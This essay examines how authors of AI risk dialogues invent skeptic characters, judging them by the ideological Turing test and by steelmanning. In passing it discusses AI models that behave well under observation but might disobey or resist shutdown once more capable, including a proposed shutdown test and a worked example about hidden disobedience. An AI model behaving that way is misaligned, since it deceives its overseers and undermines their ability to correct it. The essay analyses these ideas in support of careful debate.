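# Would the skeptics invented in AI risk dialogues pass as real ones? The ideological Turing test and steelmanning as standards

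## What is an invented skeptic, and how can one mislead?

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue through dialogues in which one character argues for the author's view and another, the invented skeptic, disagrees in lines the author also writes. Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) is a short example. A character named Supporter proposes that the United States negotiate with China over a pause in AI development, which would bind both countries and let each inspect the other. Opponent replies, "We can't unilaterally pause AI!" Supporter explains that both sides would stop. Opponent calls Supporter a fool and asks whether China will sit idle while America stops alone. They repeat this exchange several more times, until somebody cuts off Opponent's microphone.

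Dialogue is an old form. Plato used it for philosophy, and Galileo had a character called Simplicio defend the older astronomy. The form suits AI risk because much of that debate consists of objections and replies, which are easier to follow in a conversation than in a list. But Alexander wrote Opponent's lines as well as Supporter's, so a reader who has never met an opponent of a pause has to rely on Alexander's portrayal of one.

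Most of these dialogues rest on the claim that companies may build AI systems more capable than people, that such systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that the outcome may be catastrophic, perhaps the death of everyone. Developers can observe how a system behaves in training and testing, but good behavior there doesn't establish what the system, or a more capable successor, would do with more power. A character named Doomimir makes this point in Zack M. Davis's *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), a debate about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Doomimir imagines that someone captures an alien and makes her act in a play. She can learn her lines and dance steps perfectly well, Doomimir argues, but her performance gives little assurance about what she would do if she became much more intelligent. Supporter's pause is one proposed response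 to that danger.

People resist this case at different points, and "skeptic" here covers all of them. In the post *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a philosopher writes that colleagues who dismiss AI risk rarely make clear whether they think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it is not. The post argues from modest premises that caution and research are warranted. It holds that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is only a matter of time, that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away, and that reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance of it within five years. Even so, one reader who replied rejected both the probability and the conclusion, reasoning that superintelligence might arrive in any of many decades and is very unlikely to arrive in any particular one.

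A skeptic also doesn't have to think AI is harmless. The policy analyst Dean Ball describes himself as neither a "doomer" nor an "anti-doomer". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI 161 Part 2* (2026), Ball thinks people overestimate intelligence, and he rejects the warning that developers must succeed on the first try at alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what people want. Ball also thinks building minds smarter than human ones is quite risky. A dialogue whose skeptic sees nothing to worry about doesn't represent views like his.

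### Names, foils and the author's choices

Some invented skeptics, called named characters here, have the names of real people or organizations. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who presents his book *Mind Children* and its forecast of human-level AI around 2010. The book is real, but Yudkowsky wrote the replies that Moravec makes to a character named Eliezer. One reply is labeled "Imaginary Moravec", while the lines around it are labeled only with his surname. The two argue about when human-level AI will arrive rather than whether it is dangerous, but in any dispute a named character attributes invented words to someone the reader can look up. Readers can check Moravec's lines against his book and correct Yudkowsky if he is wrong, but an unfair line also wrongs a particular person.

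Chris Humbali, who interrupts the same conversation, is a foil rather than a stand-in for a particular person. A foil raises a question or a misunderstanding so that another character can answer it. Humbali claims to be the champion of calibration, intellectual humility, the outside view and reference class forecasting (predicting a case from how similar cases turned out), and mostly asks how Eliezer can be so sure. When Humbali asks "what if you're wrong?", Eliezer spends many paragraphs explaining which what-ifs deserve a person's time. Foils are useful, and many readers will have had the same question. Eliezer also remarks that Humbali can't use any of the four methods correctly, so Yudkowsky is open about having written a poor advocate for them. But a reader who has never met a good advocate still has only Humbali to judge the methods by.

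An author who invents a skeptic decides which objections the skeptic raises, which points the skeptic grants and when the skeptic says nothing. Any of these choices can favor one side, even when the dialogue looks fair. In Davis's dialogue, Simplicia doubts that the outlook is as hopeless as her opponent Doomimir maintains, but she grants that an AI's obedience can be expected to break down somewhere on the way to the most powerful superintelligence possible. One reader protested that she "concedes too much". The theorems behind her concession concern agents with preferences of their own, and the reader saw no evidence that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was such an agent. A skeptic who shared this reader's view would have disputed the point that Simplicia grants.

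Opponent's silence matters more in Alexander's dialogue. Supporter, not Opponent, raises the serious objections to a pause: China might refuse to negotiate, or might sign and then cheat, and a pause might delay the benefits of better AI or hurt the economy. Supporter answers each objection, but Opponent never takes one up, so nobody tests the answers. A skeptic who knew something about inspections might have challenged Supporter's suggestion that monitoring data centers would be less intrusive than nuclear monitoring has been.

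### Straw man, weak man and hollow man

Authors who invent an unfair opponent are often accused of building a straw man, a distorted, weaker version of a real position that they attack in place of the real one. Macagno and Walton (2017), in *Interpreting Straw Man Argumentation*, list the usual methods as misquoting, misreporting and taking a speaker's statements out of context. Scott Aikin and John Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, give an academic example. One philosopher suggests changing the American Philosophical Association's job interview system because it is expensive and stressful. Another replies that it would be undesirable to abandon the system completely, though nobody had suggested doing so.

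Opponent does the same to Supporter by turning a mutual pause into a unilateral one, and Supporter answers with quotations. The campaign group Pause AI asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. In his book, Yudkowsky denies wanting one country to stop and fall behind. The AI researcher David Krueger lists the steps toward a pause and points out that none of them has America stopping alone. Three quotations cannot show that nobody wants a unilateral pause, but they shift the burden of proof to Opponent, and Supporter asks him to name someone who does. Here the straw man distorts the author's own side. An author can as easily distort the skeptic's side, and a reader can expose that by comparing the character's lines with what real skeptics have written.

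Such a comparison is much less effective against a weak man, which is a real but poor argument from the other side that the author treats as that side's best. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, distinguished the weak man from the textbook straw man. Ribeiro (2008), in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, summarizes the difference as one between misrepresenting the strength of one opponent's argument and misrepresenting the state of the whole debate by picking a weak opponent to answer.

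In Aikin and Casey's account, the arguer picks the weakest of the opponent's actual arguments, defeats it, and then draws or implies a larger conclusion about the opponent or the opponent's case. In their example, someone defends local food because it needs less petroleum-based fertilizer, travels less far and supports nearby farms. A critic replies that the fuel savings in transport are tiny and declares the whole movement ludicrous. The critic may be right about fuel, and may have reported the claim accurately, but hasn't answered the other two reasons.

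In his comments on Alexander's dialogue, Mowshowitz writes that readers may suspect a straw man, but that most opponents of an AI pause do repeatedly deny the premise in just this way. He adds that there are other objections, some of them good, and that he himself does not think it is time to pause yet. If he is right about both the opponents and the other objections, Alexander could replace each of Opponent's lines with an exact, attributed quotation from a published article, and the charge of distortion would fail. But a reader who concluded from Opponent's defeat that the whole case against pausing had failed would still be wrong, because the dialogue leaves out anyone who understands that the pause is mutual but doubts that inspectors could enforce it. Alexander guards against that inference to some extent by having Supporter say that there are lots of reasons to worry about a pause and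 offer to debate them, but the word "every" in the title encourages it.

A hollow man is an invented opponent whose position nobody in particular holds. According to Aikin and Casey, speakers often introduce one with a phrase such as "some say", which spares them from naming anyone. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* comes close to this when Humbali suggests that general intelligence in a computer might require simulating a brain one neurotransmitter at a time, which would take far more computing power than Moravec had estimated. A "Modern person" interrupts to ask whether this isn't an obvious straw argument, and Moravec and Eliezer shout back together that people would make it. Perhaps they would, but the exchange includes no example of someone who did, so a reader has no source to check.

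The same argument can fit any of these descriptions, depending on who holds it. Mowshowitz describes a common line of reasoning that starts from the premise that a superintelligence would have limits, lists some things it could not do, and concludes that it would differ little from today's AI. He says explicitly that Ball does not make this error, so a dialogue that attributed the argument to Ball would make a straw man of him. If the dialogue gave the argument to people who do make it and treated them as the best of the opposition, they would be a weak man. If no one made the argument, the skeptic in the dialogue would be a hollow man.

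Inventing a skeptic is not wrong in itself. Aikin and Casey point out that logic textbooks are full of arguments few sensible people would make, which are used to teach the form of an error without accusing anyone of it. In their view, the fault is using a poor argument to end a discussion too early and to suggest that the other side is not competent to take part. By that standard, the skeptic's personality matters as well as the skeptic's arguments. Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) opens with Mr. Humman, a 52-year-old chess player who puts himself in the same top tier as the town's champion because he thinks the champion is a jack of all trades and therefore master of none. This gives readers reason to doubt Humman's judgment before he offers any opinion about AI.

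Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, add that the trick depends on the audience not noticing the misrepresentation, and that the only way to detect it is to know the correct representation. This is a problem for dialogues about AI risk because newcomers, who probably get the most from them, are the least able to detect the misrepresentation.

### Resemblance and strength

Complaints about an invented skeptic tend to confuse whether the character resembles real skeptics with whether the character makes the strongest case against the author.

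An exchange among readers of Davis's dialogue shows how the answers can differ. Davis had included a transcript in which GPT-4, playing an obedient assistant, agrees to let its user shut it down. One reader responded with a new dialogue in which a character named Simon Strawman cites that transcript as evidence that the model accepts correction. The reader's own character answers that typing a question about shutdown does not shut anything down, and that what matters is how the system would act if someone tried to shut it down. Another reader objected that Simon's position was too weak, and said that a better Simon would give the model a command described as ending the process and permanently deleting the model, tell the model to shut itself down, and see whether it used the command.

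Simon may well resemble people who found such transcripts reassuring. The second reader's complaint was that those people had a better argument available. A character could also mislead in the opposite way, by arguing better than any living skeptic does. Readers would then come away with a good objection but a false picture of who believes what. The economist Bryan Caplan's ideological Turing test, in which people who hold a view try to tell an imitation from a sincere statement, concerns whether a character resembles real skeptics. Steelmanning, the practice of answering the strongest version of an opposing argument, concerns how well the character argues.

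## What does the ideological Turing test measure?

Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test (ITT) in June 2011 in response to a boast by Paul Krugman, a liberal economist and newspaper columnist. In the interview *Books that Inspired a Liberal Economist*, Roell asked Krugman whether liberals feel so sure of being right that they pay little attention to conservative arguments. Krugman answered that in his experience liberals could explain what a conservative would say, because they listened, but conservatives couldn't do the same for liberals. He said that if you ask conservatives what liberals want, you get "bizarre stuff", such as the idea that liberals want everybody on trains because trains make people more susceptible to collectivism. He saw the same imbalance within economics between followers of John Maynard Keynes, who favor government spending in a slump, and their fiercest opponents.

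Caplan, a libertarian, replied in a post on Econlib, an economics website. He adapted Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. In Caplan's version everyone is human, and the impostor pretends to hold a view. Caplan proposed entering a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who had PhDs in social science. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would then join five libertarian PhDs, and libertarian readers would question them and vote. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman, and that any libertarian with a PhD from a top-ten social science program would too.

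A voter guessing among the six would pick the impostor one time in six. But Caplan's bet compares two impostors and sets no pass mark, so one of them could win even if most voters identified both.

Following the economist Don Boudreaux, he said that a fair comparison sets intellectuals against intellectuals and entertainers against entertainers. He added that the people compared should work in the same field, since nobody should expect Krugman to explain the political philosophy of the libertarian Robert Nozick. He also called the criterion imperfect, "especially for highly idiosyncratic views". This limitation matters for AI risk, where skeptics combine beliefs in unusual ways. Other skeptics might judge Dean Ball, whose views fit neither camp, to be an impostor even when he is sincere.

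Caplan's challenge doesn't quite test Krugman's claim. As one of his readers pointed out, Caplan left out the words "In my experience" when he quoted Krugman, which made an impression of some conservatives look more like a general law. Daniel Kuehn also argued in *On all this Krugman Hubub* (2011) that Krugman had in mind mainstream Keynesians and their mainstream rivals, not libertarians, in which case his claim could be true even if he lost the bet.

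### Three tests with one name

People use the name for at least three different tests, and Caplan's 2011 post contains two of them. In the first, believers in a chat room question both an imitator and a real believer and try to tell them apart. Caplan kept this version in *An ITT I Cannot Pass*, which describes non-believers mimicking believers "in a blind trial". The second test is to state opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents", which someone could do under their own name, without fooling anybody. Pablo's *Ideological Turing test*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adopts this second version as the definition.

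In the remaining version, a person who holds the view approves someone else's summary of it. When Caplan asked for examples on Econlib (2011), a reader described debates at the Long Now Foundation in which each debater had to restate the opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction.

Caplan's own attempt shows that a statement can be persuasive without sounding like the people it is meant to represent. In July 2010, eleven months before he named the test, he published on Econlib (2010) the opening statement he would have given for the conservative side in a debate with libertarians. His conservative calls liberty extremely important but not the only value that counts, would halve the government's role in the economy, and would wait two or three decades before even discussing the legalization of hard drugs. One reader found many of the arguments more convincing than Caplan's libertarian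 ones. Another said that no writer's worldview was closer to his own than the one Caplan was pretending to hold. But another objected that the statement left out the idea of conserving something, which he considered the essence of conservatism. A reader in 2011 thought it might well persuade libertarians but sounded like "a left-leaning middle-of-the-road American".

David Henderson, a fellow libertarian, offered an explanation on Econlib (2010). He thought Caplan had asked himself which arguments would be most likely to make him doubt his own libertarianism. Henderson had seen this method in 1983, when Lance Lamberton, a friend who worked in the White House, had to write an article in favor of prayer in public schools, which both men opposed. When Henderson called it the best thing Lamberton had ever written, Lamberton explained that he had written it to convince someone like himself.

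Authors who imitate their opponents using the arguments they themselves find persuasive leave out other arguments, even if those matter most to their opponents. Caplan's imagined conservative, for example, argues about immigration partly by asking whether it is reasonable to expect Mexicans to live on $10,000 a year in Mexico. A reader who followed conservative journalism closely replied that he couldn't remember any conservative saying this, and that conservatives wrote much more about American culture and the living standards of America's poor. A writer on AI risk who gives an invented skeptic the objections the writer finds hardest to answer is likely to make the same mistake.

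Brad DeLong, a liberal economist, did badly on approval. He set out Nozick's philosophy in fourteen steps and claimed that anyone who explained it successfully would see that it was self-parody. Nozick had died in 2002, so others responded for him. David Gordon, in Mises Wire's *DeLong on Nozick*, found several mistakes, and one of Caplan's readers denied that Nozick makes the claims in eight of the steps and part of a ninth. Approval is good at catching such errors, because the holder of a view can point to the sentence that is wrong, but it is a weaker test of whether the summarizer could answer a follow-up question.

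### Somin's liberal and Libresco's Christians

Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, took up Caplan's challenge within days by writing a defense of liberalism on a legal blog. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test*, he reports that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He points out that it wasn't a true Turing test, because the readers knew he was a libertarian and were on their guard. The result is hard to interpret because readers who know that an author is pretending will notice faults they would forgive in a real liberal.

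Somin also found faults in his own attempt. He had avoided the harsh rhetoric that many committed liberals use against their opponents. He had written more about absolute poverty than inequality, partly because he thought the liberal case on poverty was much stronger. And he had chosen the kind of liberal most like himself, who judges policies largely by their effect on people's welfare and trusts mainstream economics. The physicist Sean Carroll, who thought Somin "did okay", noted in *The Atheism/Religion Turing Test* (2011) that Somin's liberal sometimes seemed more concerned with disputing libertarianism than with making a positive case. Invented skeptics are especially prone to this, because most of them appear in the dialogue only to respond to the author's view.

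In 2011 Leah Libresco, then an atheist blogger, fixed the problem of readers knowing who wrote the answers by hiding the writers' identities until the voting was over. She recruited fifteen people, some atheist and some Christian, and had each answer four questions as an atheist and four as a Christian, so everyone was sincere in one round and pretending in the other. Readers rated each set of answers on a four-point scale from atheist to Christian.

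*Christian Round Winners* reports her results for the Christian round. Libresco convinced 78% of the 93 Christian judges that she was a Christian, a larger share than any real Christian did. Two other atheists convinced only 23% and 27%, but one real Christian convinced only 30%. Leaving out one participant who identified as both atheist and Christian, the eight real Christians convinced an average of about 59% of the Christian judges, and the six atheists about 49%. So the judges could tell the groups apart a little, but a vote on any single entry was poor evidence of what its author believed.

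The same entries also went to 85 atheist judges, who did worse. On average they took the real Christians for Christians 53% of the time and the impostors 55% of the time. Only 47% of them thought a Christian had written the entry that the Christian judges ranked first. Sources disagree about who should judge. Caplan gave that job to people who hold the imitated view, while *Ideological Turing Tests*, a page on the Alignment Forum, describes "outside observers" who can't distinguish the pretender from a true believer. Fifteen entries are too few to settle much, but they suggest that outsiders can find an impostor at least as convincing as a real believer. The same may apply to most newcomers to AI risk, who are also outsiders to the skeptics' side.

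Later contests produced similar surprises. *Christian Round Winners [Turing 2012]* (2012) reports that real Christians took the top three places, convincing 85% to 88% of Christian judges. Two atheists also passed, convincing 68% and 60%, while two sincere Christians convinced only 35% and 21%. Libresco wondered whether her fairly conservative Christian readers were marking down liberal Christians. In *Atheist Round Winners [Turing 2013]* (2013), two Catholics beat all five real atheists. Atheist judges rated the Catholics "very likely atheist" 42% and 36% of the time, against 28% for the most convincing atheist.

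These were blog contests with volunteer judges. In *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012), Libresco reports that the number of judges fell sharply from the early entries to the later ones as people got tired of reading. Controlled experiments give firmer numbers, but the contests do show well how judges made their decisions. In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, Libresco says that one Catholic easily won as an atheist in the first year because many atheist judges thought no Christian would like a particular webcomic. Caplan, who also voted, listed his clues in *Judge the Religious Turing Test*. He took a mention of obscure atheist authors as a sign of real atheism. He took dwelling on the problem of evil as a sign of a fake, since he had rarely heard atheists emphasize it.

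Scott Alexander, who many years later wrote a dialogue about pausing AI, raised another difficulty in a comment on Libresco's account. Sincere entrants want the judges to believe them, so they may write what a typical member of their group would say. Impostors then only have to imitate a stereotype, which is easier than imitating a person. Libresco replied that she had told sincere entrants to be honest. Alexander answered that honest entrants still have a lot of choice in what to say, since he could truthfully stress either his dislike of scholastic philosophy or his love of C.S. Lewis.

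### What a pass is evidence of

Caplan called the ability to pass the test "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom." He also thought that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be correct if explaining it leads almost automatically to agreement, as he thinks happens with free trade.

Caplan's own reason for expecting to beat Krugman counts against the first conclusion. Economists in his position, he wrote, learn Krugman's worldview "as part of the curriculum", while Krugman would have to learn theirs in his spare time. If so, Caplan's victory would mostly reflect where he went to school. Several of his readers also noticed that people with minority views hear the majority's views constantly, and that people who have changed sides can draw on memory. One reader, a socialist before he became a libertarian, was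 confident of passing but thought he would have trouble making arguments he no longer believed sound convincing.

Noah Smith, an economics writer, objected in 2014 that a person could pass the test without understanding the ideology. He compared it to the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing what the words mean. Smith thought this method would work much better for ideologies than for general conversation, because an ideology has a limited stock of questions and answers. For example, if asked to defend the starting axiom of Austrian economics, that humans act, he could paraphrase a passage from the school's website that made no sense to him. He expected to beat a sincere believer who had memorized the site less carefully. He also thought that real tests were impractical, and that daring an opponent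 to pass one was usually a way to make the opponent adopt one's own terms.

The charge of impracticality was too strong, since Libresco had already run several contests. Readers replied that the complaint about memorized answers also applies to school exams, and that a good examiner deals with it by changing the question. A mathematics student who has only memorized proofs will get stuck on a problem that needs one of them in a new form. Someone could likewise ask Smith's impostor what the axiom implies about a case the website never mentions. This is a good reply for Caplan's chat room, where voters have an hour to think of such questions. It is much weaker for Libresco's contests, in which everyone answered a fixed list. She found that her first-year questions for atheists were boring and easy to guess, and that stranger questions the next year drew more varied answers.

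A person may also understand a view and still fail the test. In a post on Econlib (2011), Caplan listed the questions most likely to expose him, including questions about the news, which he doesn't follow, questions that call for a political mood he can barely imagine, and questions that depend on a subculture's current vocabulary. He also worried that he would argue at length for things that real believers take for granted. A reader objected that most of this had nothing to do with the test's original purpose of finding out whether people can state their opponents' beliefs or know only a caricature. The reader seems right about Caplan's ignorance of sports and gossip. But what a group takes for granted is part of what it believes, so an invented skeptic who defends at length a premise that real skeptics never question gets their view partly wrong.

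But if someone does understand a view and rejects it, how strongly that counts against the view depends on how much more often people reject false views they understand than true ones they understand. If the rates were 60% and 40%, one rejection would multiply the odds that the view is false by 1.5. If people mostly reject views out of loyalty or habit, the two rates will be close to equal and the rejection will be almost no evidence either way. We also can't multiply the odds by the same amount for every dissenter, since people who know each other tend to reject the same things for the same reasons.

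Libresco's case complicates Caplan's inference. She was an atheist when she passed as a Christian in 2011, so by his reasoning her continued disagreement counted slightly against Christianity. In 2012 she became a Catholic, as Christianity Today's *Atheist Blogger Switches to Patheos Catholic Portal* reported, and the same understanding then counted slightly in its favor. She may also have passed partly because she was already becoming sympathetic to Christianity.

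A reader of Libresco's essay challenged Caplan more directly, arguing that there are many ways to be wrong and that a person who is right may know each of them only in outline. Some people who reject the consensus on climate change deny that there is a greenhouse effect, others deny that temperatures are rising, and others accept the warming but think it will do good. Someone could have sound reasons for rejecting all three positions and still be unable to impersonate a person who holds any of them. Another reader defended Caplan, arguing that if someone knows the reasoning on both sides and still prefers one, that is some evidence for it, and that someone who knows only one side probably has no answer to the other. Both readers can be right. Failing the test is weak evidence that a person's conclusion is wrong, but a good reason to distrust that person's account of what the other side thinks,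 including any lines they write for an invented skeptic.

### When the impostor is a character in a script

Readers of a dialogue can't question its characters, which removes most of what made Caplan's test demanding. A voter in a chat room could have asked Davis's Simplicia why she concedes so much about obedience breaking down, but the reader who objected to that concession could ask only Davis.

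An experiment with Turing's original test suggests how much being able to ask questions might matter. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), Rathi, Taylor and colleagues had 109 students judge 500 transcripts in which a person questioned a witness, either a human or a computer program. The questioners had been right 64.8% of the time. The students, who could only read, were right 48.6% of the time, no better than guessing. They took the best program, a version of GPT-4, for a human 78% of the time, and actual humans only 58% of the time. The questioners were recruited through social media and the students from a university, so the loss of questioning may not explain the whole gap. Programs have also improved since. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports success in Turing's harder format, in which the judge questions a human and a machine side by side. But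 the students at least read questions that an independent person had chosen to expose the witness, whereas in an invented dialogue the author chooses the questions as well as the answers.

Readers of a dialogue also know who wrote it, as Somin's readers did. This can distort their judgment in either direction, since an opponent of the author will look for faults and an admirer may assume the character is accurate. Readers can also forget what the author believes. One commenter on Libresco's essay had read Alexander's long exposition of reactionary political philosophy, in which Alexander states near the start that he doesn't believe it. The commenter forgot this while reading and was startled to be reminded at the end. Because the commenter was a progressive, the episode shows that the essay was persuasive, but not whether a reactionary would have recognized the philosophy as their own.

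A dialogue also has no sincere entries to compare the character with, so a skeptic who says no real skeptic would talk like that may be making the same mistake as the Christian judges who rejected a real Christian 70% of the time.

Approval by real skeptics is the standard that carries over best to a scripted dialogue. A skeptic can go through the character's lines, endorse the ones that state his or her view and strike out the rest. This works even when everyone knows who wrote the dialogue. But it covers only the lines in the script. Where the character gives in or falls silent, the skeptic has to supply the missing reply.

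## What does steelmanning ask for, and how does it conflict with the test?

On LessWrong, the forum where the term caught on, steelmanning a view or an argument means constructing "the strongest possible version of it". Two people working honestly on the same objection can therefore end up with different arguments if one is steelmanning it and the other is trying to pass an ideological Turing test. Suppose a skeptic says that today's AI models mostly do as people ask, so later ones probably will too. To pass the test, a person has to find out what the skeptic means by this and why the skeptic finds it convincing. Someone steelmanning the objection looks for the best argument that today's good behavior justifies confidence about later models, whether or not the skeptic has ever thought of it.

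### Two traditions under one name

The older tradition asks for accurate restatement. In 1960 the game theorist Anatol Rapoport proposed that debaters first show their opponents that they have understood them, and then look for the conditions under which the opponent's view would be true. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later turned this advice into four rules. The marketing firm Conversion Rate Experts lists them in *Use the steel man technique to persuade people who disagree with you*. The critic must first express the opponent's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the opponent thanks them and wishes they had put it that way, so the opponent decides whether the restatement is good enough. The critic then lists any points of agreement, especially unusual ones, and mentions anything they have learned from the opponent. They may criticize only after doing all of this.

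The other tradition, steelmanning, began among the rationalists, a community of bloggers and readers, many of them on LessWrong, who try to improve their own reasoning. In 2008 Steven Kaas, who blogged as Black Belt Bayesian, wrote that if you want to be on the right side of a dispute, you will refute your opponents, but if you want the truth, "you will fix your opponents' arguments for them". He added that you must fight both the creature you meet and "the most horrible thing that can be constructed from its corpse". Your opponents don't have to approve of the arguments you build for them.

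Luke Muehlhauser's *Better Disagreement* (2011) added Kaas's advice to the essayist Paul Graham's scale of disagreement, which ran from name-calling up to refuting an opponent's central point. The new top step was to improve the opponent's argument and then refute the improved version. His example was Wielenberg, an atheist who tried to repair Richard Dawkins's main argument against God and then argued that even the repaired version fails. Muehlhauser notes in a footnote that people sometimes call the improved argument a "steel man", so the term was in use by October 2011.

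It is unclear who first used the term "steelman". The *steel man* entry in Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, gives an example from 2003, but that was a joke about a straw man so big and strong that he would soon turn into steel. In June 2012, Salvatier suggested in *Meetup idea* that a local LessWrong group practice improving arguments whose conclusions its members rejected. One member asked what a steelman was, and later called steelmanning a favorite sport, though usually to humiliate the other person.

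Chana Messinger's blog post "Knocking Down a Steel Man" came out that December. Writers often cite it as the source of the term, which Messinger didn't coin but may have done the most to spread. She defined steelmanning as answering the strongest form of an opponent's argument, even when the opponent has put forward a weaker one. *Steelmanning* (^z, 2025) reproduces a passage in which she added that the practice makes people more charitable and compassionate, and keeps them from dismissing opponents too easily.

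Later writers merged the two traditions. *The eightfold path to enlightened disagreement*, a rationalist checklist, combines improving an opponent's argument with Dennett's advice to look for common ground and mention what you have learned. L'Osservatore Romano (2025), the Vatican's newspaper, credited Dennett and Graham with reconstructing an argument in its strongest form, "even improving it". But Dennett's first rule is to restate the opponent's position in a way the opponent would gladly adopt, and the highest level of Graham's scale is refuting the argument as the opponent made it. Because the two traditions have been merged, a skeptic who hears "let me steelman that" can't tell whether the speaker will try to understand the objection or change it.

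### Restating, repairing and replacing

Restating an argument makes its premises and conclusion clearer without changing them. Repairing it corrects a premise or adds a missing one, but keeps the main reason. Replacing it keeps the conclusion but gives a different reason for it.

*Updated Hierarchy of Disagreement* (2020) gives the example of a mother who insists on seat belts because it is never safe to go without one. A critic could answer that sitting in a parked car is perfectly safe, then offer her a better argument, that wearing a belt every time builds a good habit. That argument may be a good one, but it replaces her reason with the critic's, and she would probably feel misrepresented and talked down to. The critic could instead ask whether she means that driving without a belt is almost always dangerous, with exceptions like moving the car from the driveway into the garage. She would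 probably say yes, and the conversation could continue.

The replacement argument can differ greatly from what people think. In *How to come to better conclusions by playing steelman*, the steelman of the case for organic food is that monopolies are generally bad and that the seed company Monsanto could do terrible damage if it had a monopoly on food. A reader could find this persuasive without learning why most people buy organic vegetables.

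In *Against Steelmanning*, the psychologist Edward Clint (2018) distinguishes steelmanning from the principle of charity, which tells the listener to choose the more reasonable meaning only when someone's words are ambiguous. Steelmanners edit arguments even when the meaning is clear. Clint also notes that some steelmanners, instead of repairing or replacing an argument, focus on the best of the reasons a person gave, which is the reverse of attacking a weak man.

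### One objection in four versions

The lines in this table are invented. All four express the objection that today's models mostly do what people ask, so later ones probably will too.

| Version | What the skeptic argues |
|---|---|
| Straw man | No AI has ever disobeyed anyone, so no AI ever will. |
| Weak man | I asked a chatbot whether it would let people shut it down. It said yes, so there is nothing to worry about. |
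| Version its holders would endorse | Companies have released a lot of models by now, and most of them do most of what people ask. There have been failures, some of them serious, but developers usually find the cause and fix it. I haven't seen a good reason to think the next models will be different. If the record got steadily worse, I would think again. |
| Steelman | Developers make models more capable in small steps. At each step they test whether the model still obeys when it could get away with disobeying. If later models were going to disobey, the first signs would probably appear in a model too weak to do great harm, and developers could stop there. As long as the steps stay small and the tests stay good, later models will probably do as people ask. |

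The straw man replaces "mostly" with "ever" and drops "probably," so a single disobedient model would refute it. The weak man could be an exact quotation from a real person.

The version meant for people who hold the view to endorse is only a draft until they have seen it, and they might cut or add a sentence. It relies on AI models' past record, as most people do with anything that has a long one, and leaves worried people to explain why that record should stop being a good guide.

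Worried people have an explanation for today's good behavior. A model that would disobey once it had more power might behave well now, much as Doomimir's captive alien learns her lines. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that today's models have a 99% chance of behaving well in ordinary use if later models will obey, and a 90% chance if later models will disobey. Then today's good behavior multiplies the odds of later obedience by only 1.1. In the steelman, this weakness is fixed by relying on tests that are harder to pass. If the chances of passing are 99% and 33%, a pass multiplies the odds by 3.

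But to make this repair, the steelmanner has to grant that ordinary good behavior is weak evidence, take responsibility for showing that the tests work, and admit that a sudden jump in ability would undermine the conclusion. Someone who holds the endorsed version may accept none of these points.

The two versions also have different cruxes, meaning beliefs that would change a person's conclusion if they changed, so refuting one version does not necessarily answer the other. If a company made a far more capable model in one step, the steelman would lose a premise. A skeptic who relies on the record might not be persuaded, since people had predicted trouble from earlier models too. If models behaved worse each year, that skeptic would have to reconsider, while a defender of the steelman could say that the warning signs were appearing early, as expected.

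A steelmanner could also set aside the models' record and argue that customers won't pay for disobedient models, so companies will make sure that later ones obey. Some readers may find this the best argument for the skeptic's conclusion, but it replaces the skeptic's point about how models have behaved with one about markets.

### Bensinger and Davis on which should be normal

Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, thinks people should normally aim for the version of a view that its holders would endorse. His *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022) recommends organizing arguments around learning about the subject, trying to pass each other's ITTs, and finding cruxes. He cares only whether people can describe each other's beliefs and reasoning correctly, even if they get the jargon wrong.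 That removes much of Caplan's worry that questions about a subculture's vocabulary would expose him.

Bensinger's main reason is that what a person believes is a question of fact. A listener who substitutes a more sensible belief gets the fact wrong and makes the person's mistakes harder to notice and learn from. He would rather the listener say openly that the remark made them think of a different topic. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, as saying that "steel-man" versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views".

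He also quotes Yudkowsky, who recommends steelmanning to someone who has heard only Deepak Chopra's version of quantum mechanics and wonders what a smart person might say about it. In a respectful conversation, Yudkowsky would offer a steelman mainly to reveal his own assumptions. He might also accept the other person's conclusion for a different reason so they could move on, but he warns that the other person may need the original reason later.

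That could easily happen with the objection about today's models. A skeptic who trusts the record might then say that developers need no new rules about testing, since things have gone well without them. Someone who had accepted the skeptic's conclusion on the basis of the steelman couldn't agree, because the steelman depends on good tests.

Bensinger still thinks steelmanning is useful for brainstorming, and he suggests practicing with steelmen in which the writer openly says the original claim is false. He is more critical of the word "charity", which he thinks people use to mean both being friendly and being accurate about what others believe.

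Davis, who wrote the debate between Simplicia and Doomimir, replied in January 2024 that Bensinger had it backwards. He argued that an ITT measures how well you can model another person's picture of the world, whereas he usually wants to know about the world itself. He admitted that he couldn't pass as a believer in Islam or extrasensory perception, and considered this a real gap in his understanding, but not one worth the time to fill. He also didn't want his critics to have to pass an ITT first, since that would make it harder for them to tell him where he is wrong.

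He thinks steelmanning comes naturally to anyone who wants to learn. If a criticism of his ideas is faulty but a repaired version would expose a real weakness, he learns nothing by rebutting the faulty one. He compares this to programming, where people routinely modify a colleague's suggestion before accepting it and nobody takes offense. He grants that an ITT is a useful check when two people are talking past each other, and the right remedy for someone whose supposed improvements make an argument worse. But he thinks people who often need it should look for better discussion partners.

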